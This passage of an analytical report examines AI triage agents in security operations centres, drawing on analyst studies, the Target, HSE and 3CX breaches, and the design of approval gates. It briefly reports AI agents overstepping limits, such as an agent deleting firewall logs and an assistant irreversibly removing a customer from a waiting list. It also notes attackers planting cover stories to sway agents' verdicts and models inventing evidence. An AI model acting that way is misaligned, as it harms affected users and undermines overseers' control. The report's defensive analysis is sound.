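Earlier interviews concentrated on false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022) drew on 21 participants from several organisations, before language models were common in security work. Thurner and colleagues cite it among the studies that link false alarms to alert fatigue and burnout. But they also cite 2019 research by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false positives as a primary problem.

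The newer preference is evidence against the overload worry, because people who know SOC work well were asking for more false escalations. But most participants would not have to read the extra ones. Only seven of the 25 were analysts, so any majority included at least six people with other jobs. The three people the paper quotes in favour are two red teamers and an engineer. The paper also labels the preference as envisioned, so it doesn't come from working with a model that behaved this way.

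For a single alert, the preference follows from the cost threshold, as long as someone reads the escalation. For a whole queue, it can fail. Suppose the managers of the invented centre, whose four analysts have time for 90 of the 10,000 daily alerts, can choose between two settings for the agent:

| | Stricter setting | Setting that leans towards false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 85% | 95% |
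| Benign alerts escalated | 0.8% | 2% |
| Escalations a day | 88 | 209 |
| Escalations that the analysts can read | 88 | 90 |
| Attacks that the analysts find | 8.5 | 4.1 |

These figures assume that analysts pick escalations at random and recognise every attack they read about. Under the setting that leans towards false positives, the agent misses one fewer attack a day, but the analysts leave more than five of the escalated attacks unread. The team finds half as many attacks as under the stricter setting.

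The preference would be right for a larger team. Ten analysts could read all 209 escalations and find 9.5 attacks instead of 8.5, but this would take about 40 extra hours of work a day. The preference could also be harmless for the team of four if the agent ranked its escalations well, because the alerts at the top would be much the same under either setting and the analysts would never reach the additional ones.

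Participants who favoured false positives also expected people to do the final check, but the extra escalations would leave less time for it.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

Logs record what people did at the time, so they avoid some weaknesses of interviews. eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks, let its analysts query GPT-4 through an internal website. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts submitted over ten months from May 2023.

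Analysts used 31% of their queries to understand, analyse or write computer commands, and another 22% to write or edit text. A typical question was what a command did. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of all queries. The share was 3% among the 950 queries about commands, and just seven analysts made those requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context from AI and prefer to make the decision themselves.

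That may be so, but the analysts also had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command from the payroll clerk's laptop but not check whether she was on holiday. A triage agent has access to that kind of information and gives a verdict on every alert without being asked.

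Analysts could also get something close to a verdict without asking for one. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4's answer often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. Singh and colleagues classified the questions but not the answers, so the 4% figure measures only how often analysts asked for a verdict. They may have received or relied on one much more often.

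Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. A few analysts sent a large share of the queries. One sent about 600, while 34 of the 45 used the system only lightly. All 45 had volunteered for the pilot.

The log contains a few hints about how people react to errors. Thirteen analysts stopped using GPT-4 within two months, and most of them showed no sign of frustration. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request. Two others apparently also received wrong answers but kept using it for months. These cases are too few to show a pattern, and people may have stopped for reasons the log does not record.

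Singh and colleagues had no measurements of accuracy, false positives or triage speed, so they could not tell whether GPT-4 made analysts' decisions better or worse. Ndichu and colleagues note that the study covers a single organisation, and that rigorous evidence on the costs and benefits of language models in SOCs is still limited. The version of GPT-4 in the study is also more than three years old, and current models make different mistakes.

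### Time saved and time spent checking

Practitioners make claims about speed, but these are hard to verify. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in security work from three Reddit forums between December 2022 and September 2025. They could not confirm who the posters were, and paraphrased the posts to protect privacy.

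One poster, who claimed to be a senior analyst, reported that average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another said that after an employer replaced its SOAR platform with a tool based on a language model, the team spent almost four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Both could be true, since a tool that works well with one company's data may do badly with another's. Timing the same team with and without the tool would give better evidence than either post.

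A third poster claimed that AI agents had cut half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. The agents would then be passing on at most about 0.02% of them, the reverse of over-escalation. The poster did not say how many of the alerts the agents closed were real attacks, so the reduction could reflect excellent triage, missed attacks or both.

Taken together, the posts contain more complaints about wrong answers than about workload:

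| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |

Reddit posters described models that confidently gave wrong conclusions and invented evidence for them. This fits the worry about over-confidence, and also suggests that these practitioners had become warier of the models. Eighteen posts described language models as good at removing false positives, while ten complained about the time needed to check or correct their output. People who post on Reddit about new technology may be more enthusiastic, or more annoyed, than the average analyst.

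How much time a summary saves an analyst also depends on what it leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often omitted critical details or contained factual errors, but analysts and the model working together could save effort and produce clearer summaries. An analyst who reads only the agent's account of an alert could miss a log entry that would have changed the verdict.

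Trust can grow over a few months of regular use. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral researchers in a multinational company's security team for six months. They worked with the team to build AI tools for tasks such as writing log searches and tracing the root cause of an incident. The staff went from scepticism to sustained use, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to repeated improvements based on the staff's feedback. Their explanation is reasonable, but staff who had gradually stopped checking a mediocre tool would also keep using it, so sustained use shows that people find a tool worthwhile but doesn't rule out that they trust it too much.

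### How widely centres use AI, and how many alerts go unread

Estimates of how common AI is in SOCs differ widely. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts, were using AI in full production. The article does not give the number of respondents or explain how Dropzone found them. *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, which Munshaw wrote for the security company Sophos, cites an estimate from the research and advisory company Gartner that fewer than a quarter of enterprises rely on AI-enhanced security tools. Sophos also sells AI products.

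The two figures may not conflict, because one describes people who answered a survey about SOCs and the other describes enterprises in general. "Using AI" can also mean many things, so a team that uses a chatbot to tidy its reports could count as an adopter in one survey and not in another. Of the 373 posts that Nath and colleagues classified by stage of adoption, 54% described active use. Only 18% of the posts about adopted uses concerned triage or incident response, compared with 28% for scripts and searches and 26% for reports.

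Dropzone's survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. The company has an interest in a large figure, and it is unclear from ITPro's article whether an alert that a playbook closes automatically counts as uninvestigated. Still, if the true share is anywhere near half, many of the alerts an agent wrongly dismisses may be ones that nobody would have opened, and those errors leave the organisation no worse off. The agent does harm when it dismisses an attack that an analyst would have caught, or when its false escalations push a real attack further down the queue.

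British firms in the survey had the highest rates of AI use but investigated the smallest share of their alerts. A Dropzone executive blamed chatbots that work only when a person operates them, an explanation that, if true, would be a reason to buy the company's autonomous agents. Firms with the largest backlogs may also be the keenest to adopt AI, in which case AI would not be the cause of the low coverage. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations.

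Teams complained widely about false alarms whether or not they used an AI agent. Munshaw quotes a Sophos executive who cited a 2025 survey by the security training organisation SANS, in which 73% of security teams named false positives as their top challenge in detection, a higher share than in earlier surveys. This shows how much pressure teams are under, but not whether language models have added to it.

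### Whether analysts are losing skills

Gartner also predicts, as Munshaw reports it, that up to 75% of SOC teams may see their expertise erode by 2030 if analysts spend years approving AI decisions instead of doing investigations themselves. Munshaw gives no method for the forecast and does not explain how much a team's skills would have to decline for the team to count. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since any share of 75% or less would fit.

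Loss of skill was another envisioned risk in Thurner and colleagues' study. One analyst compared it to the loss of map-reading and feared a generation of staff who could not work without AI. Nath and colleagues report that practitioners expect AI to take over the entry-level work that gives people the experience they need to supervise it. Bainbridge made much the same argument about industrial plants in 1983.

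AI could also help people learn. One head of security told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made preparing new staff much faster, especially in an Indian office with high turnover. In eSentire's log, 29% of queries asked for a definition or an explanation. An analyst who asks what a command does might remember the answer next time, or might never bother to learn it. A detailed enough log could help distinguish these cases by showing whether the same person kept asking about the same thing.

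The rate at which analysts overrule an agent can be a misleading measure of their judgement, even though it seems more direct, because it also depends on how often the agent is right. If only 20% of an agent's escalations are real attacks, analysts who make no mistakes will overrule 80%. If that rate later falls to 60%, the analysts may have begun to accept false escalations without checking, or the agent may have improved so that 40% of its escalations are real. Both changes would look the same in the log unless somebody independently established which alerts came from attacks.

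Time records have the same weakness, because analysts who close alerts faster may be working more efficiently or reading less. To measure erosion, a centre would have to test its analysts every few months on alerts with known answers, without AI help. Comparing them with similar analysts who had worked without AI would help separate the effects of AI from those of experience. The centre could also plant wrong verdicts among the agent's real ones, as the phishing trial did, and see whether analysts catch fewer after a year than in the first month.

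## Incidents: warnings that were ignored and automated responses that did harm

Investigations of serious breaches also show how people treat warnings, because they reconstruct which alerts came in, who saw them and what those people did. In three well-documented attacks, security software detected the intruders days before anyone stopped them. The victims were the American retailer Target in 2013, Ireland's health service in 2021, and 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, in 2023. None of these attacks involved a triage agent built on a language model, so they are evidence about how people respond to older tools. They also help explain why a security team might not let its software act on its own.

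### Target's unanswered alerts

In November 2013, thieves got into Target's network with login details they had apparently stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put software on the tills to copy card details as customers paid. They took the details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and security companies' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic work. It gives this sequence:

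- Around 28 November, Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server.
- On 30 November, by which time most of the tills were infected, the thieves installed software to move the stolen data out of the network. FireEye, a separate detection product, raised urgent alerts about the same server.
- On 2 December, data began to leave. The thieves updated their software twice around midnight, and FireEye raised more alerts.
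- On 12 December, the US Department of Justice contacted Target, whose officials testified that they had not known of the breach until then.

Target's security team had about two days between FireEye's first alerts and the first theft of data, and another ten days before the government contacted Target. Two products had flagged the same server, and FireEye had identified the outside servers that would receive the data.

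The committee couldn't establish why nobody reacted, so this may not be a case of alert fatigue. It notes that one alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and that staff might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. It doesn't report how many alerts FireEye raised in a normal week, how many were false, or whether anyone opened these. The staff may have stopped trusting FireEye's alerts, run out of time, or looked at the alerts and misjudged them.

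The reason staff ignored warnings seems clearer at Neiman Marcus, another American retailer. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, attackers there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives. If this second-hand account is accurate, the alarms were real, so a large number of alerts doesn't always mean that precision is low.

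False alarms may also have weakened Target's defences before the breach. FireEye could delete malware automatically, but Target's team had turned this function off, so an alert had no effect unless a person acted on it. The vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, according to experts quoted by Reuters and relayed in the DataBreaches.net post. The function was known for mistaking legitimate data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic.

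Automatic deletion might not have ended the attack, because the thieves were still inside the network and could have tried again with different software. But the committee concludes that Target could have stopped the data from leaving if it had acted on what FireEye found.

### Four responses to the same attacker in Ireland

The evidence from Ireland is better. The country's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), commissioned an independent review after a ransomware attack in May 2021. The resulting report, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), draws on internal emails, interviews and another company's forensic investigation.

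An HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use, but it was set only to record them, not to block them. The attacker then did little until 7 May, when the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers.

Nobody at the HSE noticed these detections until a security contractor emailed about them on 12 May. The HSE's security team scanned the two servers the contractor had named. The next day the contractor wrote again about unhandled threats, dating back to 7 May, on at least 16 systems. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The attacker ran the ransomware at about one o'clock the following morning. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of the IT environment, and recovery took more than four months.

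Other organisations noticed the same attacker that week:

| Organisation | Date of warning | Response | What happened on 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 12 and 13 May | Scanned two servers, then asked for servers to be restarted | Ransomware ran |
| "Hospital C" | 10 May | Asked its contractor, who said the risk was low | Ransomware ran |
| "Hospital A" | 12 May | Hired incident specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall | No ransomware ran |
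| Department of Health | 13 May | Hired incident specialists, who put new detection software on most systems | The new software blocked the ransomware on most systems |

PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department of Health did. Because the attacker and the week were the same, this comparison gives some idea of how a different response would have turned out, which the Target case does not. But the four organisations differed in other ways. Hospital A already had a suitable security tool, and the HSE had far more computers to protect. Hospital A also did not escape entirely, because the attacker had already gained access to some of its data.

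Hospital A had warned the HSE. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, names Beaumont as the hospital that raised the alarm on 12 May. The hospital suspected that the malicious activity was coming from the HSE. HSE staff investigated for a day and wrongly concluded that they were "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". They did not connect the hospital's warning with the contractor's emails.

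PwC found that staff lacked the expertise to see what the detections meant and had no procedure for responding to them. The HSE had about 15 full-time cybersecurity posts for more than 70,000 devices, filled mostly by people with a general IT background, and nobody monitored the antivirus software around the clock. PwC doesn't blame the volume of alerts. Too many alerts may also have contributed, but the attack encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts, so the HSE could not establish what its staff would have seen there.

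Cutting false alarms would have done little to help a team that didn't recognise Cobalt Strike. A triage agent might have helped more by explaining that the same attack tool on six servers often precedes ransomware, provided someone was there to read it. To that extent, the HSE's experience supports using such agents.

Hospital C's experience supports the worry about over-confidence. Its staff sensibly asked their contractor whether the Cobalt Strike alerts mattered. The contractor replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. Hospital C accepted the answer without investigating, as the informed analysts in Bono's phishing trial often did when the agent wrongly called an email benign. The contractor was not an AI, but the hospital could have caught its mistake as it would an AI's, by checking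 whether the files were still there.

### 3CX and the familiar false positive

The person in charge at 3CX did not take a warning seriously, and later explained why. On 22 March 2023, the security company SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of 3CX's desktop app on the computers of SentinelOne customers. SentinelOne's software flagged the app because of its behaviour and quarantined the installers by default.

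SentinelOne's software was right, because attackers had hidden malicious code in a genuine update that carried 3CX's valid digital signature. Investigators hired by 3CX link the attackers to North Korea with high confidence in 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response*.

Many people assumed the alerts were mistaken. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that users began discussing supposed false positives online the same day. According to TechTarget, moderators on 3CX's forum appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to raise the problem with that company. The security company Fortinet says many organisations set exceptions, which stop a security tool from acting on a program.

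Nick Galea, the chief executive of 3CX, had seen an antivirus alert too. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, he said that security products flagged the app "quite frequently" because of the way internet phone software works. The company made one check, uploading the app to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. None flagged it, "so we just left it at that", he said. A week after the spike, on 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, issued an alert, *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), the next day.

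Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of earlier false alarms leading someone to disbelieve a real one. Galea was explaining his own mistake after the event, and he was running a software company, not working in a SOC. But analysts who have closed the same alert many times would recognise his reasoning.

3CX read too much into the clean VirusTotal scan, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did with empty searches. Scanners that look for known malicious files can easily miss new malicious code, so 3CX should have given the clean result little weight against a sudden wave of behaviour-based detections.

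The exceptions were probably more dangerous than an ordinary wrong dismissal, because an exception can suppress later alerts about the app that an analyst would otherwise see. Fortinet describes some of these exceptions as poorly scoped, meaning they allowed more than they needed to.

Galea's assumption would have been a bad reason to do nothing even if it had been right nearly every time. Suppose security products had wrongly flagged the app once a month for ten years, and the next alarm was real. Someone who ignored every alarm would have been right 120 times out of 121. By the cost rule for escalation, a thorough check is worthwhile at those odds if missing a real attack is more than 120 times as bad as checking unnecessarily. Missing the attack at 3CX was surely worse than that. Galea thought it likely that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded the infected update, while a proper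 investigation might have taken an engineer a few days.

### Why ignored warnings look obvious afterwards

Nobody commissions a review when staff are right to ignore an alert, so cases like these show that people can ignore a real warning, and in some detail how it happens, but not how often. If 3CX's earlier flags were all false alarms, as Galea implied, ignoring them did no harm and left no public record.

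Investigators also know which alerts mattered. The Senate committee could pick out the FireEye alerts from 30 November because it knew that thieves had installed software that day. Target's staff had to find them among whatever else had arrived, which the committee's report doesn't describe. Judging whether the staff were careless would require all the alerts from that week and some idea of how many were false. Ignoring one urgent alert out of three is a serious failure, but a team that missed one among several thousand identical alerts may have had no practical way to find it.

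First-hand accounts can also leave out the most useful part. 3CX's *Security Incident Update* begins its account on 29 March, when "a third party" reported the attack. Outsiders know about the previous week's warnings only because Galea spoke to a journalist and customers had complained in public. An organisation without a public forum could ignore a warning for a week and leave much less trace of it.

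### When the response itself does harm

The same cases show why people hesitate to act on an alarm, or to let software act on it. After the ransomware ran, HSE staff decided to cut the national health network's connections and switch off every system. This removed the attacker's access, and PwC doesn't criticise the decision. But clinicians across the country also lost patient records, laboratory systems and email, including on machines that the ransomware had not reached. Many went back to pen and paper. Software that took the same step because of a false alarm would have done much of that harm with no attack to stop.

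Waiting for permission to switch systems back on did harm too. The HSE told hospitals to shut down and await instructions, but a central authority that had to approve everything could not consider each hospital's circumstances quickly enough. PwC reports that "Hospital B" instead had outside specialists confirm that it was unaffected, and so could provide critical radiotherapy within the first week. The review also lists Hospital B among the places where the ransomware ran, so perhaps only part of the hospital was unaffected.

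3CX acknowledged that antivirus products had flagged its desktop app and in many cases uninstalled it. To an office that relied on the app for its calls, this correct response would have looked the same as a false alarm. Some of these customers had reason to set an exception to get their phones working, but doing so removed the protection that had just stopped a malicious app.

Another security company, Huntress, chose not to act automatically. *3CX VoIP Software Compromise Supply Chain Threats* reports that about 8,000 of the computers Huntress monitored ran 3CX software, and that it had sent customers 2,783 incident reports about the compromised app. Huntress could have isolated those computers from the network, but doing so automatically might have taken customers' phone systems offline. It urged customers to remove the software instead, which in effect left each customer to approve any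 action on its own computers.

That choice carried a risk, since the malicious app could keep running until somebody read the report, and Huntress had to make it without knowing whether the delay would do harm. It is unclear whether it did. 3CX claimed early on that the attackers had selected only some victims for the next stage and that the vast majority of systems were never infected, but it was still investigating and had a strong incentive to play the attack down.

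Security teams could also contain the attack without isolating computers. SentinelOne's software quarantined the installer and left the rest of the computer alone. 3CX recommended its web version as a replacement and claimed it did 95% of what the desktop app did. If both claims held for a particular customer, removing the app by mistake would have inconvenienced staff for a morning, while wrongly isolating the computers that ran the phone system could have left the office unable to take calls.

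## How an approval gate for irreversible actions works

Huntress reported the compromised 3CX app and left its customers to decide what to do. An approval gate builds that sort of decision into the workflow. Without one, an action may go ahead before anyone can object. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents involving AI agents into types, including one in which an agent completes a consequential action without pausing for human approval.

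### From proposal to log entry

Suppose the agent investigating the payroll clerk's 02:40 login concludes that a thief has her password and proposes to disable her account. A well-designed gate would handle the proposal as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured request that names the action, the account and the log entries it relies on. It does not have the credentials to disable the account itself.
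2. A separate program applies rules that the SOC wrote in advance. It finds that the account belongs to payroll and that salaries go out this morning, so it classifies the action as needing approval.
3. The workflow pauses. The agent can keep reading logs but cannot touch the account.
4. A person with authority over this kind of action sees the request and approves, rejects or changes it.
5. An approval permits one action, disabling this clerk's account, and expires after a set time, such as ten minutes.
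6. Just before acting, the software checks that the approval still stands and that the facts behind it haven't changed. A colleague may by now have reached the clerk, who is on holiday and did log in.
7. The software disables the account, confirms that any open sessions have ended, and records the request, the approver and the result in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The gate works only if the agent lacks the credentials to act alone, because an agent that can disable accounts can do so even when instructed to ask first. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. For high-impact actions, the agency recommends issuing credentials only when they are needed.

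The order of the rules matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. Any action that the rules don't cover therefore needs approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a more flexible system. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible, and a language model judges only the last group, which includes clicking a button. This should reduce interruptions, but an error by the model could let a harmful action through without approval.

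### What an approval covers

An approval can fail even when the person made the right decision. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the software then did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script.

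A team of agents can also act on the wrong target. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which an analyst agent worked out that an intruder was on a machine called vpn-gw-2. The lead agent had contained vpn-gw-1 and refused to change the target, and the final record still listed vpn-gw-1. A human approver could have caught this mistake if the request had named vpn-gw-1 and included the evidence about vpn-gw-2, but not if it had only mentioned "isolating the compromised gateway".

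Santos-Grueiro proposes checking three conditions at the moment of execution: a live approval exists for exactly this action and target, the facts it depends on are current, and any earlier steps are complete. All three must hold for the same approval. Suppose one manager approves locking the clerk's account, new evidence arrives, and a second manager approves the lock based on the new evidence but later withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for current evidence will find both, even though the only remaining approval, the first manager's, was based on the old evidence.

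In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed software bugs and tried to publish the code after its owner had withdrawn permission. A system that checked only the state of the code published it in all 12 cases, while one that rechecked the permission published it in none. The recheck added less than a millisecond on average. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and the toolkit for the coding agent OpenHands both run an approved action without rechecking, so a SOC that builds on either would have to add this step.

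It is harder to decide how long an approval should last. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission that made sense at the start of a task may not make sense fifty steps later. But people who are asked again too often get tired and grant broad permissions that the software remembers. Limiting each approval to one use avoids some of this problem, because an unused approval for a single action can do little damage.

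### Sorting actions by their consequences

As the missed payroll example showed, the rules shouldn't rely on whether an administrator can undo an action, because the harm can remain afterwards. A technician can easily reconnect a clinic's server, but if the outage interrupted patients' treatment, they have still lost their appointments.

Even small changes can be impossible to undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

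Taking a copy first can make some actions reversible. In the system described in *Parallax* (2026), software saves the state of a file or database before an agent changes or deletes it. This doesn't work for sending emails or changing other organisations' systems, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for those actions.

Reversibility also depends on the time of day. Disabling the clerk's account at 02:40 harms nobody until she needs it, so the SOC could let the agent disable it automatically, provided a person reviews the lock by 07:00. After 07:00, the same action could stop the payroll and should need approval.

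Rules also have to consider how many systems an action affects. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines this with reversibility in a formula for repairing software services:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is an estimate of how much the action would affect, *B*max is the largest such estimate among the actions being considered, and *r* is a reversibility score from 0 to 1. Restarting a service scores 0.1 and restoring an old configuration scores 0.9. The software acts without approval if *RC* is at least 0.6.

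A SOC should avoid two weaknesses in this formula. First, an action's score depends on the impact of the other options. Suppose a restart would affect ten services. If no other option affects more, *RC* is 0.1 and a person must approve the restart. If another option would affect 100, *RC* rises to 0.91 and the restart goes ahead automatically, although it would do the same damage. Second, restoring a configuration can never score below 0.9, so it never needs approval, however many systems it affects. A fixed scale for impact, with a limit above which every action needs approval, would solve both problems.

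That limit should also apply to the total across all computers. Isolating one laptop is a small step, but Huntress sent customers nearly 2,800 reports about the 3CX app. Under a policy that applied the limit only to each computer separately, an AI could have isolated every computer in those reports without anyone's approval.

The remaining criterion is the strength of the evidence, which ordinary software can partly check. The company e2e-assure, which monitors other organisations' systems, requires its AI to cite the log entries behind each conclusion. A program then retrieves those entries and tests whether their contents match the AI's claims. Checking only that the entries exist would not be enough. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an entry missing from the evidence, but only 56% to 68% of the entries they cited for real attacks belonged to the attack.

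### Why the agent's confidence should not open the gate

Letting an agent act alone when it is confident enough is simpler than requiring approval, but raising the confidence threshold may prevent few wrongful actions. Canale simulated software that contained threats automatically when its stated confidence was 80% or more, and about two of its 16 actions a day were wrongful. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 of 14, or about one in 11. If the model's confidence had been well calibrated, no more than one in 20 would have been wrong at that threshold. These numbers are small and come from a simulation.

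The 80% policy also contained fewer attacks than human review of every alert (17 of 73, compared with 32), though it was faster, taking a median of 8.9 minutes compared with 28.7. It presumably contained fewer because it took no action on attacks where the model's confidence was low.

Attackers can also influence an agent's confidence. An intruder may be able to write much of the text an agent reads, including command lines and the reasons given for emergency access. Canale found that models dismissed more attacks when these fields contained a plausible cover story. An intruder might use the same method to make an agent certain that a healthy server is infected, so that the SOC shuts it down.

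Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't measure how much harm a wrong action would do. A 95% chance of being right may be enough to isolate a spare laptop but far too low to isolate a hospital's main server. Low confidence can still be a useful reason to add a check. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a SOC system that sends a case to a person whenever its model is very uncertain. However, high confidence should not remove a check that the rules require.

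### What the approver should see

An approver who sees only a fluent summary and an "approve" button has little basis for a decision. The table shows a more useful request. In this example, an intruder may be on a company's only domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Disconnect server DC-1 from the network and leave it switched on |
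| Evidence for | At 03:10 an administrator's account copied the password database, using a laptop with a recent malware alert |
| Evidence against | The same account backs up that database most Sunday nights |
| Not checked | Whether a backup was due tonight; the backup team has not replied |
| Effect on the business | About 2,000 staff will be unable to sign in |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the server and test that sign-in works |
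| Smaller alternative | Disable the administrator's account and isolate the laptop |

The unchecked item may be the most valuable line, because one phone call could settle the matter. An agent that has committed to a theory may be bad at finding evidence against it, so a separate agent could supply that evidence, as the Adversary did in AIDA. In Vallabhaneni and colleagues' design, the agent must attach a script for undoing each action, and software first tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to see whether it would cut off something essential.

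The smaller alternative often makes the hard choice unnecessary. Here it might remove the intruder's access while 2,000 people keep working. To use it, approvers need to be able to edit a request as well as accept or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, found that some offer only "allow" and "deny". After any edit, the software should reclassify the action, since the new version could affect more systems than the original.

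Choosing the approver is difficult because there may be no one person who knows enough. An experienced analyst can judge whether an intruder copied the database, but the manager who runs the service knows how much harm an outage would do. e2e-assure has experienced staff check its AI, because a junior analyst may not recognise a convincing but wrong analysis.

### When waiting is worth it

A gate prevents some wrong actions but delays the right ones. The following quantities are enough to compare the two:

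- *q* is the probability that the proposed action is wrong.
- *d* is the probability that a reviewer catches a wrong action.
- *H* is the harm that a wrong action does.
- *L* is the expected harm from delaying a right one.
- *c* is the cost of the review.

Without a gate, the expected loss is *q* × *H*. With a gate, wrong actions that the reviewer misses cost *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*, delays to right actions cost (1 − *q*) × *L*, and the review costs *c*. The gate is therefore worthwhile when

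*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*

The left side is the expected harm of wrong actions that review would catch, and the right side is the expected harm of delay plus the cost of review.

This example uses invented figures. Suppose half of the agent's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, which is close to the 46% of false escalations that analysts overruled in Bono's trial. Each approval delays the action by 15 minutes and costs £10 in staff time. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs £120, because its user loses four hours of work at £30 an hour. Wrongly isolating a domain controller costs £240,000, because 2,000 people each lose the same amount of time. A ransomware attack would cost £1 million, and the 15-minute delay raises the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points if the intruder is on a laptop and by 2 percentage points if the intruder is on the domain controller.

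| | Ordinary laptop | Only domain controller |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong action (*H*) | £120 | £240,000 |
| Expected harm of delay (*L*) | £2,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm that review prevents | £30 | £60,000 |
| Expected harm of delay plus review | £1,010 | £10,010 |
| Better choice | Act at once | Require approval |

The laptop result would change if isolating that machine did more than about £4,000 of damage, as it might if the clerk were using it to run the payroll. The rules therefore need to account for what each machine is used for.

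The domain controller result also depends on the agent's error rate. The fewer wrong proposals the agent makes, the faster review has to be to remain worthwhile. If only one proposal in ten were wrong, review would prevent £12,000 of expected harm but cost £18,010, so it would be better to let the agent act without review. Cutting the wait to five minutes would reduce the cost to about £6,000 and make the gate worthwhile again.

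Almost all of the delay is likely to be the time a person takes to respond. Vallabhaneni and colleagues claim their system completes the full cycle, including human approval, in a median of 6.3 seconds, but their timings stop when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. In Bono's trial, analysts overruled 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. At an error rate of 50%, if each of these rejections led to a further £200,000 of expected harm, they would add £12,000 to the cost of the domain controller gate, which would still be worthwhile.

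Money is a crude measure of harms that an organisation could never accept, such as a patient's death. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns finance, argues that if an action could cause harm that is both irreversible and intolerable, the agent should either never have permission to take it or have to use a separate, non-AI process with its own authorisation, because detecting or reversing a mistake is not enough.

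### Five actions under one policy

Applied to five common actions, the rule could lead to a policy like this:

| Action | Normal treatment | Exception | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching an alert (looking up related information) | Automatic | Sending files outside the company needs approval | Keep the file inside |
| Revoking a session (signing a user out) | Automatic, with notice to the user | Accounts that run essential services need approval | Ask another analyst |
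| Isolating a laptop | Automatic, up to five an hour | Listed critical laptops, and any beyond the limit, need approval | Ask the on-call manager |
| Isolating a domain controller | Approval by a senior analyst and the service's manager | Emergency override | Use the smaller alternative and call the next person |
| Wiping a disk | Approval by two people, after copying the disk | None | Do nothing |

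Enrichment can include irreversible actions, even though the agent mostly reads. If it uploads a suspicious payroll file to a public scanning service, for example, nobody can take the file back. Revoking a session makes the real user spend a minute signing back in, but a thief who knows the password can also sign in again, so revocation may have to be combined with a password reset.

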